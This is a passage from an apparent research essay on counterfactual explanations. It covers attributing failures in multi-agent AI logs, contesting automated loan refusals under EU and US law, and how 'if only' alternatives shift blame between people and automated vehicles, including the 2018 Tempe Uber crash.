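### Do reviewers favour late or conspicuous steps?

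The available measurements don't show a general tendency to blame late steps, although researchers often warn about confusing the visible failure with its source. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) says that model judges often mistake symptoms for causes, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) warns that people who inspect only the last few steps will miss early errors. Both warnings suggest such a tendency.

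For human reviewers, the best evidence is indirect. Naagarajan and Streif calculated that the step experts labelled in Who&When comes, on average, 37% of the way through the short logs and 46% of the way through the long ones. These averages show no sign of a strong preference for late steps, but they can't rule one out, because nobody knows where the labels should have been. The experts also spent between 23 and 31 hours each on the task, and an overseer who has only a few minutes and is under pressure from a customer may read the logs differently.

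Model judges sometimes favor early steps. In 32 failed airline runs of at least six steps, GPT-4o picked one of the first two steps 18 times and matched the late "give-up" label only 6 times. Its choices may have been reasonable, since the prompt didn't explain that labeling convention. When Naagarajan and Streif explained it to another model, Mistral-Small-24B, its average choice in one set of runs moved from 14% to 54% of the way through the log, and its accuracy rose from 41% to 85%. The prompt's wording can evidently matter more than any fixed preference of the model.

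Xu and Gao's experiments also count against a simple bias towards the end. In the text-game logs, the agent's written reasoning stopped at the planted error, so the researchers added a bland sentence to every later step to make the reasoning run to the end. Of the 536 answers that three models had originally got right, only one moved to the final step. Rewording the error also made little difference to the two models tested this way, so those models weren't just reacting to a striking phrase.

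However, training can bias models towards later steps. Xu and Gao trained smaller models on the benchmark's labels, and these models scored almost 100%. When they added task-related reasoning to the steps after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points because the models had learned to rely on where the reasoning stopped. Every answer that became wrong was a step after the error, mostly towards the end of the log.

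None of this tests whether an unusual but harmless event attracts attention. Researchers could take failed runs like the booking, add a timeout to half of them, and see whether people or models name that step more often. They could also move the timeout earlier or later to separate the effect of its being unusual from the effect of its position.

### Which step is worth repairing?

An overseer usually wants an explanation to help prevent the next failure, not to assign blame. With the error rates above, the booking team buys a ticket for the wrong date in 5% of cases. Halving the planner's misreadings would reduce this to 2.5%. Making the checker compare every date would reduce it to zero, and would also catch wrong dates that came from the search tool. Asking customers to confirm before payment could catch all of these errors and any dates that customers mistyped, but it would interrupt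 every booking.

The earliest error is therefore not always the best one to repair. An explanation that named only step 1 would probably lead the overseer to work on the planner and leave the checker unchanged. A more useful explanation would be, "The planner misread the date, and the checker would have caught the error if it had compared the flight with the request."

The choice of rule matters even more when overseers combine many logs. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods often chose the wrong step in individual runs but correctly identified which agent made the most decisive errors across the long logs. Overseers could use such a tally to find where a system needs work. But if the booking team failed a hundred times in the same way, the earliest-error rule would count a hundred errors by the planner and none by the checker, although the checker could have prevented every failure.

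## Which alternatives help a person contest a decision?

An overseer who studies a failed agent run usually wants to repair the system, but a refused applicant may just want the bank to change its decision. The counterfactual "if you had asked for 10" shows the applicant how to satisfy the formula but gives them no reason to think the bank made a mistake. "If you had lived in an unlisted postcode" is useless advice for most people, but it might persuade a regulator that the formula is unlawful.

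Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish algorithmic recourse from contesting a decision. Recourse aims to change a future decision and assumes that the past one was sound. A person who contests a decision suspects an error in the past decision and wants to change it. Huang and Grote argue that no single counterfactual can be expected to serve both purposes. Advice must concern features people can change, but the features a decision maker has no right to use, such as race and sex, tend to be hard to change.

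A filter that keeps only actionable features hides discrimination more than it hides clerical errors. If a bank had recorded an income of 30 for someone who earned 33, "if your income had been 33" would expose the mistake at once, although it looks like ordinary advice. The filter therefore leaves some grounds for appeal in place but removes evidence that the rules themselves are wrong.

*Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a bank that refuses a 65-year-old applicant mainly because of age. The bank would have approved the applicant if they were five to ten years younger, or if they had $50,000 less debt and earned $20,000 more a year. A filter that removed the explanation about age would leave only the one about debt and income. The paper compares this to a landlord whose building burned because its materials broke fire regulations. The landlord could truthfully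 tell the tenants that the fire would not have spread if they had owned no books or furniture and had installed fountains along the walls. The tenants could act on this in their next home, but they wouldn't learn that they had a legal claim.

Filters can also leave people with no workable advice, which sometimes happened when Budde and colleagues let people exclude features. Some of these people may have no option left except to contest the decision.

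### Evidence that a decision was fair

Leben (2023), in *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions*, argues that explanations matter to refused applicants because they provide evidence about whether the decision was fair. Leben starts from the principle that only features plausibly under people's control can justify treating them differently, and distinguishes two kinds of evidence:

- **Positive evidence:** a change under the person's control would have led to a better decision.
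- **Negative evidence:** a change to an irrelevant attribute, such as sex or race, would not have led to a better decision.

Positive evidence, unlike actionable advice, can include changes the person can no longer make. Our applicant could have made the payment they missed four months ago, so it counts as positive evidence even though they can't go back and make it. Negative evidence is a kind of semi-factual, such as "even if you had been a man, we would still have refused".

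Our bank can easily produce positive evidence, because the applicant could have asked for less. But a bank that discriminated by subtracting 6 points from every woman's score could produce it too, since a woman who was 6 points short could still have succeeded by asking for 2 thousand less. Positive evidence shows that an applicant could have overcome the rules, not that the rules were fair. Leben requires both kinds of evidence, and in cases like this the negative kind matters more.

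If we regard the postcode as irrelevant, the bank fails the negative test for our applicant, because an unlisted postcode would have raised the score from 12 to 18. Suppose another applicant in a listed postcode scores 5. An unlisted postcode would raise this to 11, so the bank could truthfully write, "Even if you had lived elsewhere, we would still have refused." The rule lowered both scores by 6 points, but only the applicant near the threshold would learn that it had affected them. Leben allows for degrees of negative evidence and treats a slight change in the likelihood of approval as better than a large one. A bank could apply this idea by reporting how much the score would change, as well as whether the decision would.

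Someone also has to decide which attributes to test. Leben expects organisations to justify their choice, but a bank that considers postcodes relevant would leave them off the list. Testing attributes one at a time isn't enough. Huang and Grote describe a hiring model that would still reject a candidate if she were white, or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. With five suspect attributes and one alternative value for each, there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations to check.

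Leben supports the focus on control with the envelope experiment described earlier, in which readers wished that the player had chosen the other envelope. This support is weaker than it seems, because the players were guessing blindly and mostly wished that something else had been different. An applicant who could not have known that asking for 10 would succeed might likewise wish that something other than their own request had been different.

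Leben also argues that a company that has made a fair decision doesn't owe the applicant personal advice, even if the applicant would welcome it. Putting fairness before advice seems reasonable for a bank that can provide only one kind of explanation. But the applicant first needs evidence that the decision was fair, and often gets advice instead.

### Who knows what a person can change?

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan warned early on about explanations that highlight a few features for people to change. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, they identify four assumptions that designers easily overlook.

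One action can change several features, but designers assume that a change in a feature corresponds to an action. Someone who moves to a better-paid job also resets their length of employment, so a lender that scores both income and length of employment may refuse them again. Someone who stays and waits for a raise improves both, so they would need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests. Causal recourse addresses this problem directly, provided that the designer has the right causal model and knows which of these actions the person would take.

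They also assume that data about other customers can put different changes on a common scale. As the distance formula showed, such a scale doesn't measure how hard a change would be for this applicant. Budde and colleagues propose asking applicants, who have little reason to lie because false answers would get them worse advice. However, an applicant who explains that they can't work longer hours because of an illness has told the lender something private. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox, because a lender would have to intrude on people's lives to give advice that respects their choices.

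A further assumption is that the features matter only for this decision. An applicant told to earn more and owe less might change jobs for better health insurance, unaware that the lender also favors people who stay in the same job. The lender could reduce this risk by adding "provided you stay in your present job" to the explanation.

Finally, designers tend to assume that the model is stable, that moving further in the right direction always helps, and that the decision is either yes or no. A lender might favour people who have spent two to four years in a job but not those who have spent five or more, so an applicant could wait too long. Lenders also set interest rates, so an explanation of how to get a loan may only describe how to get an expensive one, and the lender could pick the target rate that earns it the most. A written promise that named the rate would largely solve this problem.

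Most of these objections are about bad advice, and engineers have at least partial replies to them, but one consequence is harder to fix. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations based on the easiest changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on a characteristic such as race, and mislead people into thinking that they controlled the outcome. Better information about what people can change makes this problem worse. For example, our bank's letters would leave out the postcode more reliably as the bank learned more accurately what each applicant could easily change.

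Barocas and colleagues propose that lenders should at least disclose how they choose explanations, and that lawmakers consider requiring lenders to act in the applicant's interest, as a lawyer must for a client. Disclosure alone would help our applicant, because a note that "we considered only things you can change" would alert them to ask about the things they can't.

### What would it take to overturn a decision?

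Huang and Grote distinguish evidence strong enough to trigger a review from evidence strong enough to overturn the decision. They think an explanation supports contestability if it meets the lower standard.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, ask what would meet the higher one and conclude that ordinary counterfactuals don't. Suppose our bank refuses someone with an income of 32.9 and would have approved them at 33. If two people this similar deserve the same decision, the counterfactual shows that one of the two decisions is wrong. But the mistake might be the approval at 33, so the counterfactual doesn't show that the bank was wrong to refuse this applicant.

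Freiesleben and colleagues identify three stronger grounds for an appeal. The data may contain an error that changed the decision. The decision maker may have overlooked evidence that its model doesn't use. For example, a student accused of cheating may produce earlier drafts of the essay. Finally, equally good models may disagree about the person.

The last ground arises because many models can fit the same data about equally well, and arbitrary choices in training partly determine which one a bank gets. Suppose a bank trained 100 such models, and 70 would refuse an applicant while 30 would approve. If approval is correct, 70 of the models are wrong, and if refusal is correct, 30 are. So a model picked at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

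This is a good reason to review the decision, but it seems a weaker reason to overturn it than Freiesleben and colleagues suggest. The 30% is the risk before the bank picks a model. Once the bank has picked one that refuses, we can't tell from that figure whether refusal was the mistake.

Their approach also takes the decision maker's aims as given and sets aside ethical objections. If people in the listed postcodes do repay less often, the bank's rule could pass all of these tests. Huang and Grote's account covers this case better. They argue that a person may rely on any counterfactual that changes a feature the decision maker has no right to use, even if a smaller change to something else would also have changed the decision. Counterfactuals therefore seem to be poor evidence that a bank misjudged someone's chances of repaying, but good evidence that it relied on something it shouldn't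 have.

Even then, the applicant usually needs other facts. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skill service jobs after he did badly on personality tests. The counterfactual "if he had not scored badly, he would have got an interview" was essential to his complaint. But he also had to connect his scores to his bipolar disorder and show that the disorder didn't affect his work. He could do this because he had reports from earlier jobs. Another candidate with the same score and explanation might not have had such reports.

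The five explanations in our loan case would support very different appeals:

| If only… | What the applicant would have to show | Result if they succeed |
|---|---|---|
| income had been 33 | payslips for 3 in overtime that the bank left out | the score rises to 18 and the bank approves |
| debt had been 4 | proof that they have repaid a loan of 6 that is still on file | approval, though a repaid loan of 5 would leave them at 17 |
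| the request had been for 10 | evidence that the formula ignores, such as an offer from a guarantor | a person has to judge, because the score stays at 12 |
| the last missed payment had been ten months ago | a statement proving that the recent payment went through | approval, if they missed no other payment in the past ten months |
| the home had been in another postcode | that the bank may not lawfully use its list | approval, and probably a review of other refusals in those postcodes |

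The request for 10 gives the least support to an appeal, because the applicant did ask for 12 and has no error to point to. People would probably also find this change the easiest to imagine. An appeal based on the postcode would be the most far-reaching, but also the most difficult. Huang and Grote note that postcodes can stand in for race in segregated areas, and that this kind of indirect discrimination is legally complex. The postcode counterfactual might be enough to trigger a review, but the applicant would need data about other people to win.

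A counterfactual is an inefficient way to find the errors in the table. If the bank explained the refusal by the amount requested, the applicant would not learn that it had the wrong income on file. Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to check for mistakes.

To find problems with the rules, they propose letting people put a limited number of their own "what if" questions to the model. The limit protects the model and other people's data, but people can run out of questions before they reach the right one. An applicant who thinks "if only I had asked for less" may use them all on the amount and the missed payment. Huang and Grote therefore suggest providing case workers, who know which features have caused trouble before. As a cheaper safeguard, the bank could test a standard list of suspect features for every refusal, without using up the applicant's questions.

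### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone. When it permits such a decision on the basis of a contract or the person's consent, Article 22(3) gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the right to express a point of view should let people submit evidence that the model ignored.

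In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what people need to know to use these rights. A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit too low. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it gave her even suggested that her credit was very good.

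The Court of Justice held that the main purpose of an explanation in such cases is to let the person express a view and contest the decision. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. The judges also suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far "a variation" in their data would have changed the result.

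They did not specify which variation. According to an expert the Austrian court appointed, the data about CK included her date of birth, address and sex. A counterfactual about any of these details would describe a variation, but each one would support a very different complaint. Our bank could argue that its letter about asking for 10 also meets the standard.

Other parts of the judgment count against that reading. An applicant whose letter mentions only the amount won't learn that the bank used their postcode. If the explanation exists mainly to help people contest decisions, the most relevant variations seem to be those that could reveal an error or an improper rule. This is an inference from the Court's reasoning, and the Court did not decide the point.

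The judges also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to keep something secret must show it to the regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests. This process can be slow. In CK's case, an Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had failed to inform her properly, and more than five years later the dispute was still about what it had to tell her.

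**Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds another right to an explanation.** It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including most systems that assess creditworthiness. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so it can help when an official makes the final choice. But it doesn't mention counterfactuals either, and the phrase "main elements" leaves the organisation a good deal of room to choose what to include.

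Article 86 was originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, in some cases until December 2027. Because Article 86 depends on which systems count as high-risk, applicants may not yet be able to rely on it against a lender in late 2026.

**American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, not counterfactuals.** Barocas and colleagues describe the rules as they stood in 2019. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, actual reasons and include every principal one. In practice, lenders give no more than four. They don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so they can cite "length of residence" without saying whether the residence was too short.

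Official guidance suggests that lenders can find the reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose the people whom our bank only just approved had these averages:

| Factor | Average points | Our applicant's points | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| amount requested | −30 | −36 | 6 |
| postcode | −1 | −6 | 5 |
| months since the last missed payment | 7 | 4 | 3 |
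| debt | −9 | −10 | 1 |
| income | 52 | 60 | none |

The bank would then list the postcode as the second of four reasons. It would not mention income, the best explanation according to the distance formula described earlier. This method lists the factors that counted most against the applicant, whether or not they can change them, so in this case it helps more with an appeal.

This method can still miss an unfair rule if the rule disadvantages nearly everyone in the comparison group. If five in six of those who only just passed also lived in listed postcodes, their average for that factor would be −5 and the applicant's shortfall would be only 1. Barocas and colleagues also say it is unclear whether lenders use this method.

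A specific reason can still give the applicant nothing to challenge. Leben describes how Bank of America refused a credit card to Joseph, a Californian with an excellent credit score of 820. In its letter, the bank said it had based the decision partly on a score from another company, SageStream. When Joseph asked SageStream how it had calculated the score, he couldn't get a satisfactory answer.

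### Do explanations lead people to appeal?

No known experiment has given different counterfactuals to people who were refused and measured how many appealed or how many appeals succeeded. The arguments above about which explanations help people contest decisions therefore cover only what the explanations could support, not what people do with them.

Studies of people's reactions suggest that advice might even discourage appeals. In Langer and Valera's experiment, a refusal seemed fairer to people when the explanation gave advice than when it named a cause. People who think a decision was fair are probably less likely to challenge it, even if it was wrong. By contrast, some of VanNostrand and colleagues' participants became suspicious when an explanation seemed backwards. We can't tell from either result how many people would have appealed.

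A useful experiment would give each participant a file on a refused loan. Some refusals would be sound, and others would be unsound because researchers had planted a wrong income or a forbidden postcode rule in the file. Participants would receive a letter about the amount, a letter about the postcode, both explanations or neither, and could then pay a small fee to appeal. If a letter raised appeals from 20% to 40% for both kinds of refusal, it would only have made people more willing to complain. It would have helped them contest the decision if appeals rose only for unsound refusals and people named the right error.

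Researchers would also need to test the appeal process. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) describes five kinds of barrier to challenging an algorithmic decision, and not knowing the reasons is only one. A company may offer no way to appeal, for example, or set standards that nobody can meet. The official reviewing the appeal may also share the applicant's habits of thought. A reviewer who thinks "if only they had asked for less" could easily uphold the refusal without looking at the postcode list, so researchers should vary what reviewers see as well.

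## How does the chosen alternative shift blame between people and machines?

A reviewer who thinks "if only the applicant had asked for less" may also start to feel that the applicant caused the refusal. The stakes are higher when an AI system contributes to a death. "If the driver had been watching, the pedestrian would have lived" and "if the software had braked, the pedestrian would have lived" can both be true of the same crash, but the first focuses on the driver and the second on the software and the company that built it. Whoever chooses between them may influence who loses a job, pays damages or faces a criminal charge.

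### How imagined alternatives change blame

In the coin-toss game, people expected the player who went second to feel guiltier. Miller and Gunasegaram also tested whether people criticise others more for later choices. Students read an article and listed the questions they thought a teacher might ask about it, but the teacher's questions were different. Students were less critical if the teacher had written the questions before they made their lists than afterwards. In a second study, participants played the teacher. They chose easier questions when the student had finished studying than when the student had not started, presumably because they feared more blame if their choice came last.

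If this also held for decisions that people share with AI, an official who approves a system's recommendation would get extra blame just for acting last.

Blame also depends on whether the alternative would have changed the outcome. Nyla Branscombe and colleagues reported in 1996 that people found more fault with someone after imagining that the person would have prevented the harm by acting differently, and less after imagining that acting differently would have made no difference. Rachel McCloy and Ruth Byrne found in 2002 that "if only" thoughts strengthened people's judgments that an event had caused an outcome, while "even if" thoughts weakened them. So a semi-factual could lead people to blame a company less than it deserves, even though it can also spare an applicant mistaken regret.

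People can also imagine things turning out worse. Suppose two people each try to poison a colleague, but one of the colleagues spills the drink. Byrne reports that people blame someone whose harmful action did no damage as much as someone whose identical action did, once they can imagine how the damage could have happened. This seems to improve their judgment, since both poisoners did the same thing. If the finding also holds for carelessness, a report on a near miss could make an AI company look much more culpable by describing the accident that almost happened.

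Other alternatives provide excuses. In experiments that Byrne describes, people rated immoral actions, such as an airline passenger demanding that the crew move a Muslim passenger out of the next seat, at about 5 to 10 on a scale from 0 (not at all acceptable) to 100. They then completed the sentence "it would be morally acceptable if…", for instance by imagining that the other passenger had been rude, and rated the action again, this time at about 45 to 50. Ratings also rose when people had only 20 seconds to read and think. But the second question asked people to judge the action given the circumstances they had just imagined, so some of them may have been rating a different action, not forgiving the original one.

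### What else people consider

A counterfactual alone doesn't determine who is to blame. A passenger could often have prevented a crash by grabbing the wheel, but we rarely blame passengers for failing to.

*Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?* (Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues, 2024) summarises a fuller account of blame that Bertram Malle and colleagues proposed in 2014. In this account, people first ask whether someone caused the harm intentionally. If so, they consider the person's reasons. If not, they ask whether the person had an obligation to prevent the harm, foresaw it and could have prevented it. "If the passenger had grabbed the wheel, the car would have missed the cyclist" answers only whether the passenger could have prevented the harm.

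Stojilović and colleagues tested a simplified version of this model with 2,647 people, who read about a taxi that hit another car at a busy junction and injured that car's driver. The taxi had either a human driver or an automated system. Participants rated the taxi's blame from 0 to 100, learned five more facts, and rated it again. The facts varied at random, so some people read that the crash was foreseeable and others that it wasn't.

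Learning that the crash was intentional raised blame by 8.9 points, and learning that the driver or system wanted it to happen raised it by 5.5. People also assigned less blame when the crash was unforeseeable or when the driver or system had tried to prevent it. But they blamed drivers and systems that were incapable of preventing the crash 4.6 points more than capable ones, the opposite of what the model predicts. Perhaps they thought that an incapable driver shouldn't have been on the road, in which case they were imagining an earlier alternative than the researchers had in mind.

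### When a human and a machine both make a mistake

Most automated systems still involve a person. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. People put nearly all the blame on the second driver, with no reliable difference between humans and machines. In other stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in, so both had made a mistake. The table shows how much people blamed the machine (the car or its maker) in these stories, on a scale from 0 to 100 that combines ratings of blame and causal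 responsibility.

| Who was in control | First experiment (786 people) | Second experiment (382 people) |
|---|---|---|
| machine only | 68.0 | 75.6 |
| machine driving, human supervising | 57.2 | 59.5 |
| human driving, machine supervising | 53.4 | 48.5 |

People blamed the machine less when it shared control with a human, although the machine behaved the same way. In the shared cars, people blamed the human more than the machine, with an estimated difference of about 17 points in both experiments.

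The pedestrian would have been saved if either the human or the machine had swerved, so the counterfactuals don't explain this difference. People seem to expect different things of humans and machines, even when both have the same alternatives.

Awad and colleagues' results also count against the worry that whoever acts last gets more blame. The second driver had the final chance to prevent the death, but across five experiments the second driver's estimated blame ranged from 6.8 points below the main driver's to 1.7 points above it. This doesn't contradict the teacher studies, because the temporal order effect applies to independent events, and the second driver's failure to step in mattered only because the main driver had already made a mistake.

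The tendency to blame the human appeared in all five experiments, but its size varied a lot, so we can't assume that humans always take most of the blame. It fell to 3.6 points when the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, and was only 2.6 points in the largest experiment, which had 2,000 people.

However, even a small tendency could be unfair to drivers. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* points out that people find it difficult to take over immediately when automation fails. The statement "If the driver had taken over in time, the crash would not have happened" may be true, but it can describe something that few drivers could have done.

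### Do people blame machines more for the same mistake?

When only one driver is involved, people usually judge machines more harshly than humans. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021), 198 people read stories about crashes in simple or complex driving situations. Another 317 read stories that also included novel situations, such as having to cross the central line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. Each person read only about human drivers or only about machines.

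In the second study, average blame was about 73 out of 100 for mistakes in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. This makes sense if people assign more blame when a better outcome would have been easy to achieve. Machines received somewhat more blame than humans overall, although the difference was inconclusive for simple situations. Participants also rated identical situations as harder for a machine, but they evidently made little allowance for this, because they still blamed the machine more.

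Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, showed 206 people six traffic incidents. People blamed the automated car more than the human driver in five of them, but blamed the human driver more in the sixth, where a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of it. A follow-up experiment linked this reversal to how easily a human could have foreseen the accident. An experienced driver knows that people may step out from behind a bus, so "if only the driver had slowed down" is a more reasonable criticism of a human than of a machine that people think lacks this knowledge.

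**Missing information may explain part of the difference in blame.** Before learning any details, participants in Stojilović and colleagues' study blamed the automated taxi slightly more than the human driver (64.0 versus 59.8), but the difference disappeared after they learned the five facts. People may fill gaps in a story with unfavourable guesses about machines.

But people given the facts still treated the two crashes differently in some respects. They gave the company behind the automated taxi 68.4 points of blame, compared with 34.8 for the human driver's company. They also blamed the injured person a little more when the taxi was automated (26.3 points, compared with 20.9). Because people can blame one party more without blaming another less, an explanation that draws attention to one party need not reduce the blame on another.

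Julian De Freitas and colleagues proposed in 2025 that counterfactual thinking helps explain why people hold the makers of automated cars liable. They studied crashes in which another driver was at fault. When the blameless car was automated, people paid more attention to it, more readily considered what it might have done differently, and then held its maker more liable. This is the closest link so far between mutability and blame for machines, although the participants imagined these alternatives without reading an explanation from an AI system.

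Legal training does not seem to remove the difference. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 967 American trial judges to evaluate either fault or damages in an accident. The judges assigned more responsibility to a self-driving car than to a human driver who caused the same accident, and awarded more compensation for identical injuries when the car was self-driving.

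Real verdicts can combine both patterns. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility for a fatal crash to the driver and one-third to Tesla. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot and had looked away to find a dropped phone when the car killed a woman standing by the road. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxi Companies Must Always Pay* explains that these fell on Tesla alone, so the company bore most of the cost even though the driver received most of the blame.

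### Blame without control

People who can't control a machine may still share the blame for what it does. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants. They compared the owner of a fully automated car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi, after each vehicle injured a pedestrian in the same way. None of the three was driving, but participants held the owner and the driverless taxi passenger more responsible than the ordinary taxi passenger. The results were similar in China and South Korea, and they were also similar whether or not the person was in the car.

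Participants expected these people to have foreseen what could happen when they used a driverless car, but did not think they had more control over the driving. This suggests that the preference for controllable events does not fully explain who gets the blame.

The two could be compatible, though. A passenger in a driverless taxi can't control the steering but did choose the taxi. If people think "if only he had taken an ordinary taxi", they are still undoing a controllable action, just an earlier one. Measuring beliefs about control over the driving would not detect this. Researchers could test for it by asking people to complete an "if only" sentence before they assign responsibility.

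An explanation could encourage either thought. "If the passenger had taken an ordinary taxi, the accident would not have happened" is probably true, but it doesn't show whether the passenger had any reason to expect an accident.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car fitted with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator was sitting in the driver's seat so that she could take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds from the car's records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

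- **5.6 seconds before impact:** the car's radar detected the pedestrian about 350 feet away, and the system classified her as a vehicle.
- **Over the next four seconds:** the system changed its classification several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each change made it disregard her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
- **1.2 seconds before impact:** the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to wait for one second before responding to an emergency, in case of a false alarm.
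- **0.2 seconds before impact:** the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually.
- **0.02 seconds before impact:** the operator began to steer. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The operator's phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it.

The investigation supports several "if only" statements:

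| If only… | Evidence | Who stands out |
|---|---|---|
| the operator had been watching the road | she would have had two to four seconds to react, which was probably enough | the operator |
| the software had remembered the pedestrian's movements and allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks | in Uber's simulation, a later version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash | the software and its engineers |
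| Uber had left the car's factory-fitted emergency braking switched on | it avoided the crash in 17 of Volvo's 20 simulations and cut the speed to under 10 mph in the other three | Uber's managers |
| Uber had kept a second operator in the car | Uber had stopped using one about five months earlier, but nobody has tested whether one would have prevented the crash | Uber's managers |
| the pedestrian had waited for the car to pass | its headlights were visible to her from 350 feet away, and Arizona law required her to give way | the pedestrian |

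The simulations deserve some caution because Volvo and Uber each tested their own technology, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But an independent British laboratory recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard version of the car, which either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before hitting it.

If the usual mutability biases apply, people should find it easiest to imagine the two individuals acting differently. The operator broke a rule by using her phone, which was within her control, and she looked down just before the crash. The pedestrian's decision to cross there was also recent and controllable. Uber had made its decisions about braking and staffing months earlier, so by March they were a normal part of every test drive.

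The NTSB's conclusions follow a similar order. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision as contributing factors, followed by the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight. This order doesn't show that mutability influenced the investigators, who had good reasons to emphasise the operator's failure to do her main job. The NTSB also states that it does not assign blame, but a reader who remembers only the probable cause will miss the other factors.

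There is a strong case for giving more weight to the company's decisions. The NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times with the system driving. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy in the eleven months to February 2018, but it rarely checked its in-car camera recordings. A more attentive operator would probably have prevented this crash, but working emergency braking would also have offered some protection on any other night when an operator looked away.

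**"Even if" statements about the last second can excuse either side.** Someone defending Uber could say, "Even if the system had braked as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would still have hit the pedestrian", because the system did not allow braking hard enough to avoid the collision. Someone defending the operator could say, "Even if she had reacted as soon as she looked up, she could not have avoided the crash." The NTSB's findings support both statements.

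Both explanations are misleading because they start too late. The operator should have looked up sooner, and the software should have predicted the pedestrian's path sooner. Uber had also limited braking to 0.71 g, although police tests suggested that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. Choosing when events could have gone differently is therefore another way to shift blame, even if the explanation mentions no other person or machine.

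In practice, the alternatives used to prevent another crash differed from the one used to assign punishment. By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had put a second operator back in the car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, changed how the software tracked pedestrians and installed cameras that alerted operators who looked away. The city used rocks to replace a decorative brick path near the crash site that looked like a walkway. A county prosecutor brought no criminal charges against Uber, but the operator was charged with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

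The difference in punishment shows that the alternative that best explains who broke a rule may not be the one that would best protect future pedestrians. It doesn't prove that people blamed the wrong party, since criminal law requires specific evidence against a specific defendant.

### Would an AI system's explanation have the same effect?

Experiments have shown that imagined alternatives can change how people assign blame, and that people judge machines differently from humans. No study appears to have given people different AI-generated counterfactuals about the same accident and measured whom they blamed, so the claim that these explanations shift blame in practice is an inference.

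The effect could be weaker than the psychology suggests. People may distrust an explanation from the system involved in the crash, or from its maker. A jury would also hear many other facts, and in Stojilović and colleagues' experiment, extra facts removed the difference in blame between the human and the automated driver. The effect is more likely to matter when someone reads one short explanation and has no other account to compare it with, which is usually the case for a refused loan applicant.

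A further concern is that the standard algorithms change only the inputs, never the system itself. The Tempe car's inputs came from its sensors, so an algorithm could produce the explanation that the car would have braked if the pedestrian had been somewhere else or had moved differently. It would not produce the explanation that the car would have braked if Uber's engineers had designed the software to remember her movements, because that is a change to the system. It also could not include the second operator or Volvo's emergency braking, because neither was an input.

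A standard counterfactual explanation of the crash would thus have focused on the victim, even if nobody had intended it to. The same limitation applies to our bank's algorithm, which can show that the applicant would have succeeded with a different postcode, but not that they would have succeeded if the bank had never written the postcode rule.

An experiment could use the Tempe crash to test whether a fuller account of events weakens a counterfactual's effect on blame. Half the participants would read the full sequence of events, and the other half would read a brief summary. All participants would then read one counterfactual, about the operator, the software, Uber's managers or the pedestrian, and rate how much each of the four was to blame. If the counterfactual affected only the people who read the summary, a company could largely solve the problem by publishing a fuller account. If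 it affected both groups equally, even a complete and accurate report could mislead people by emphasising one alternative.
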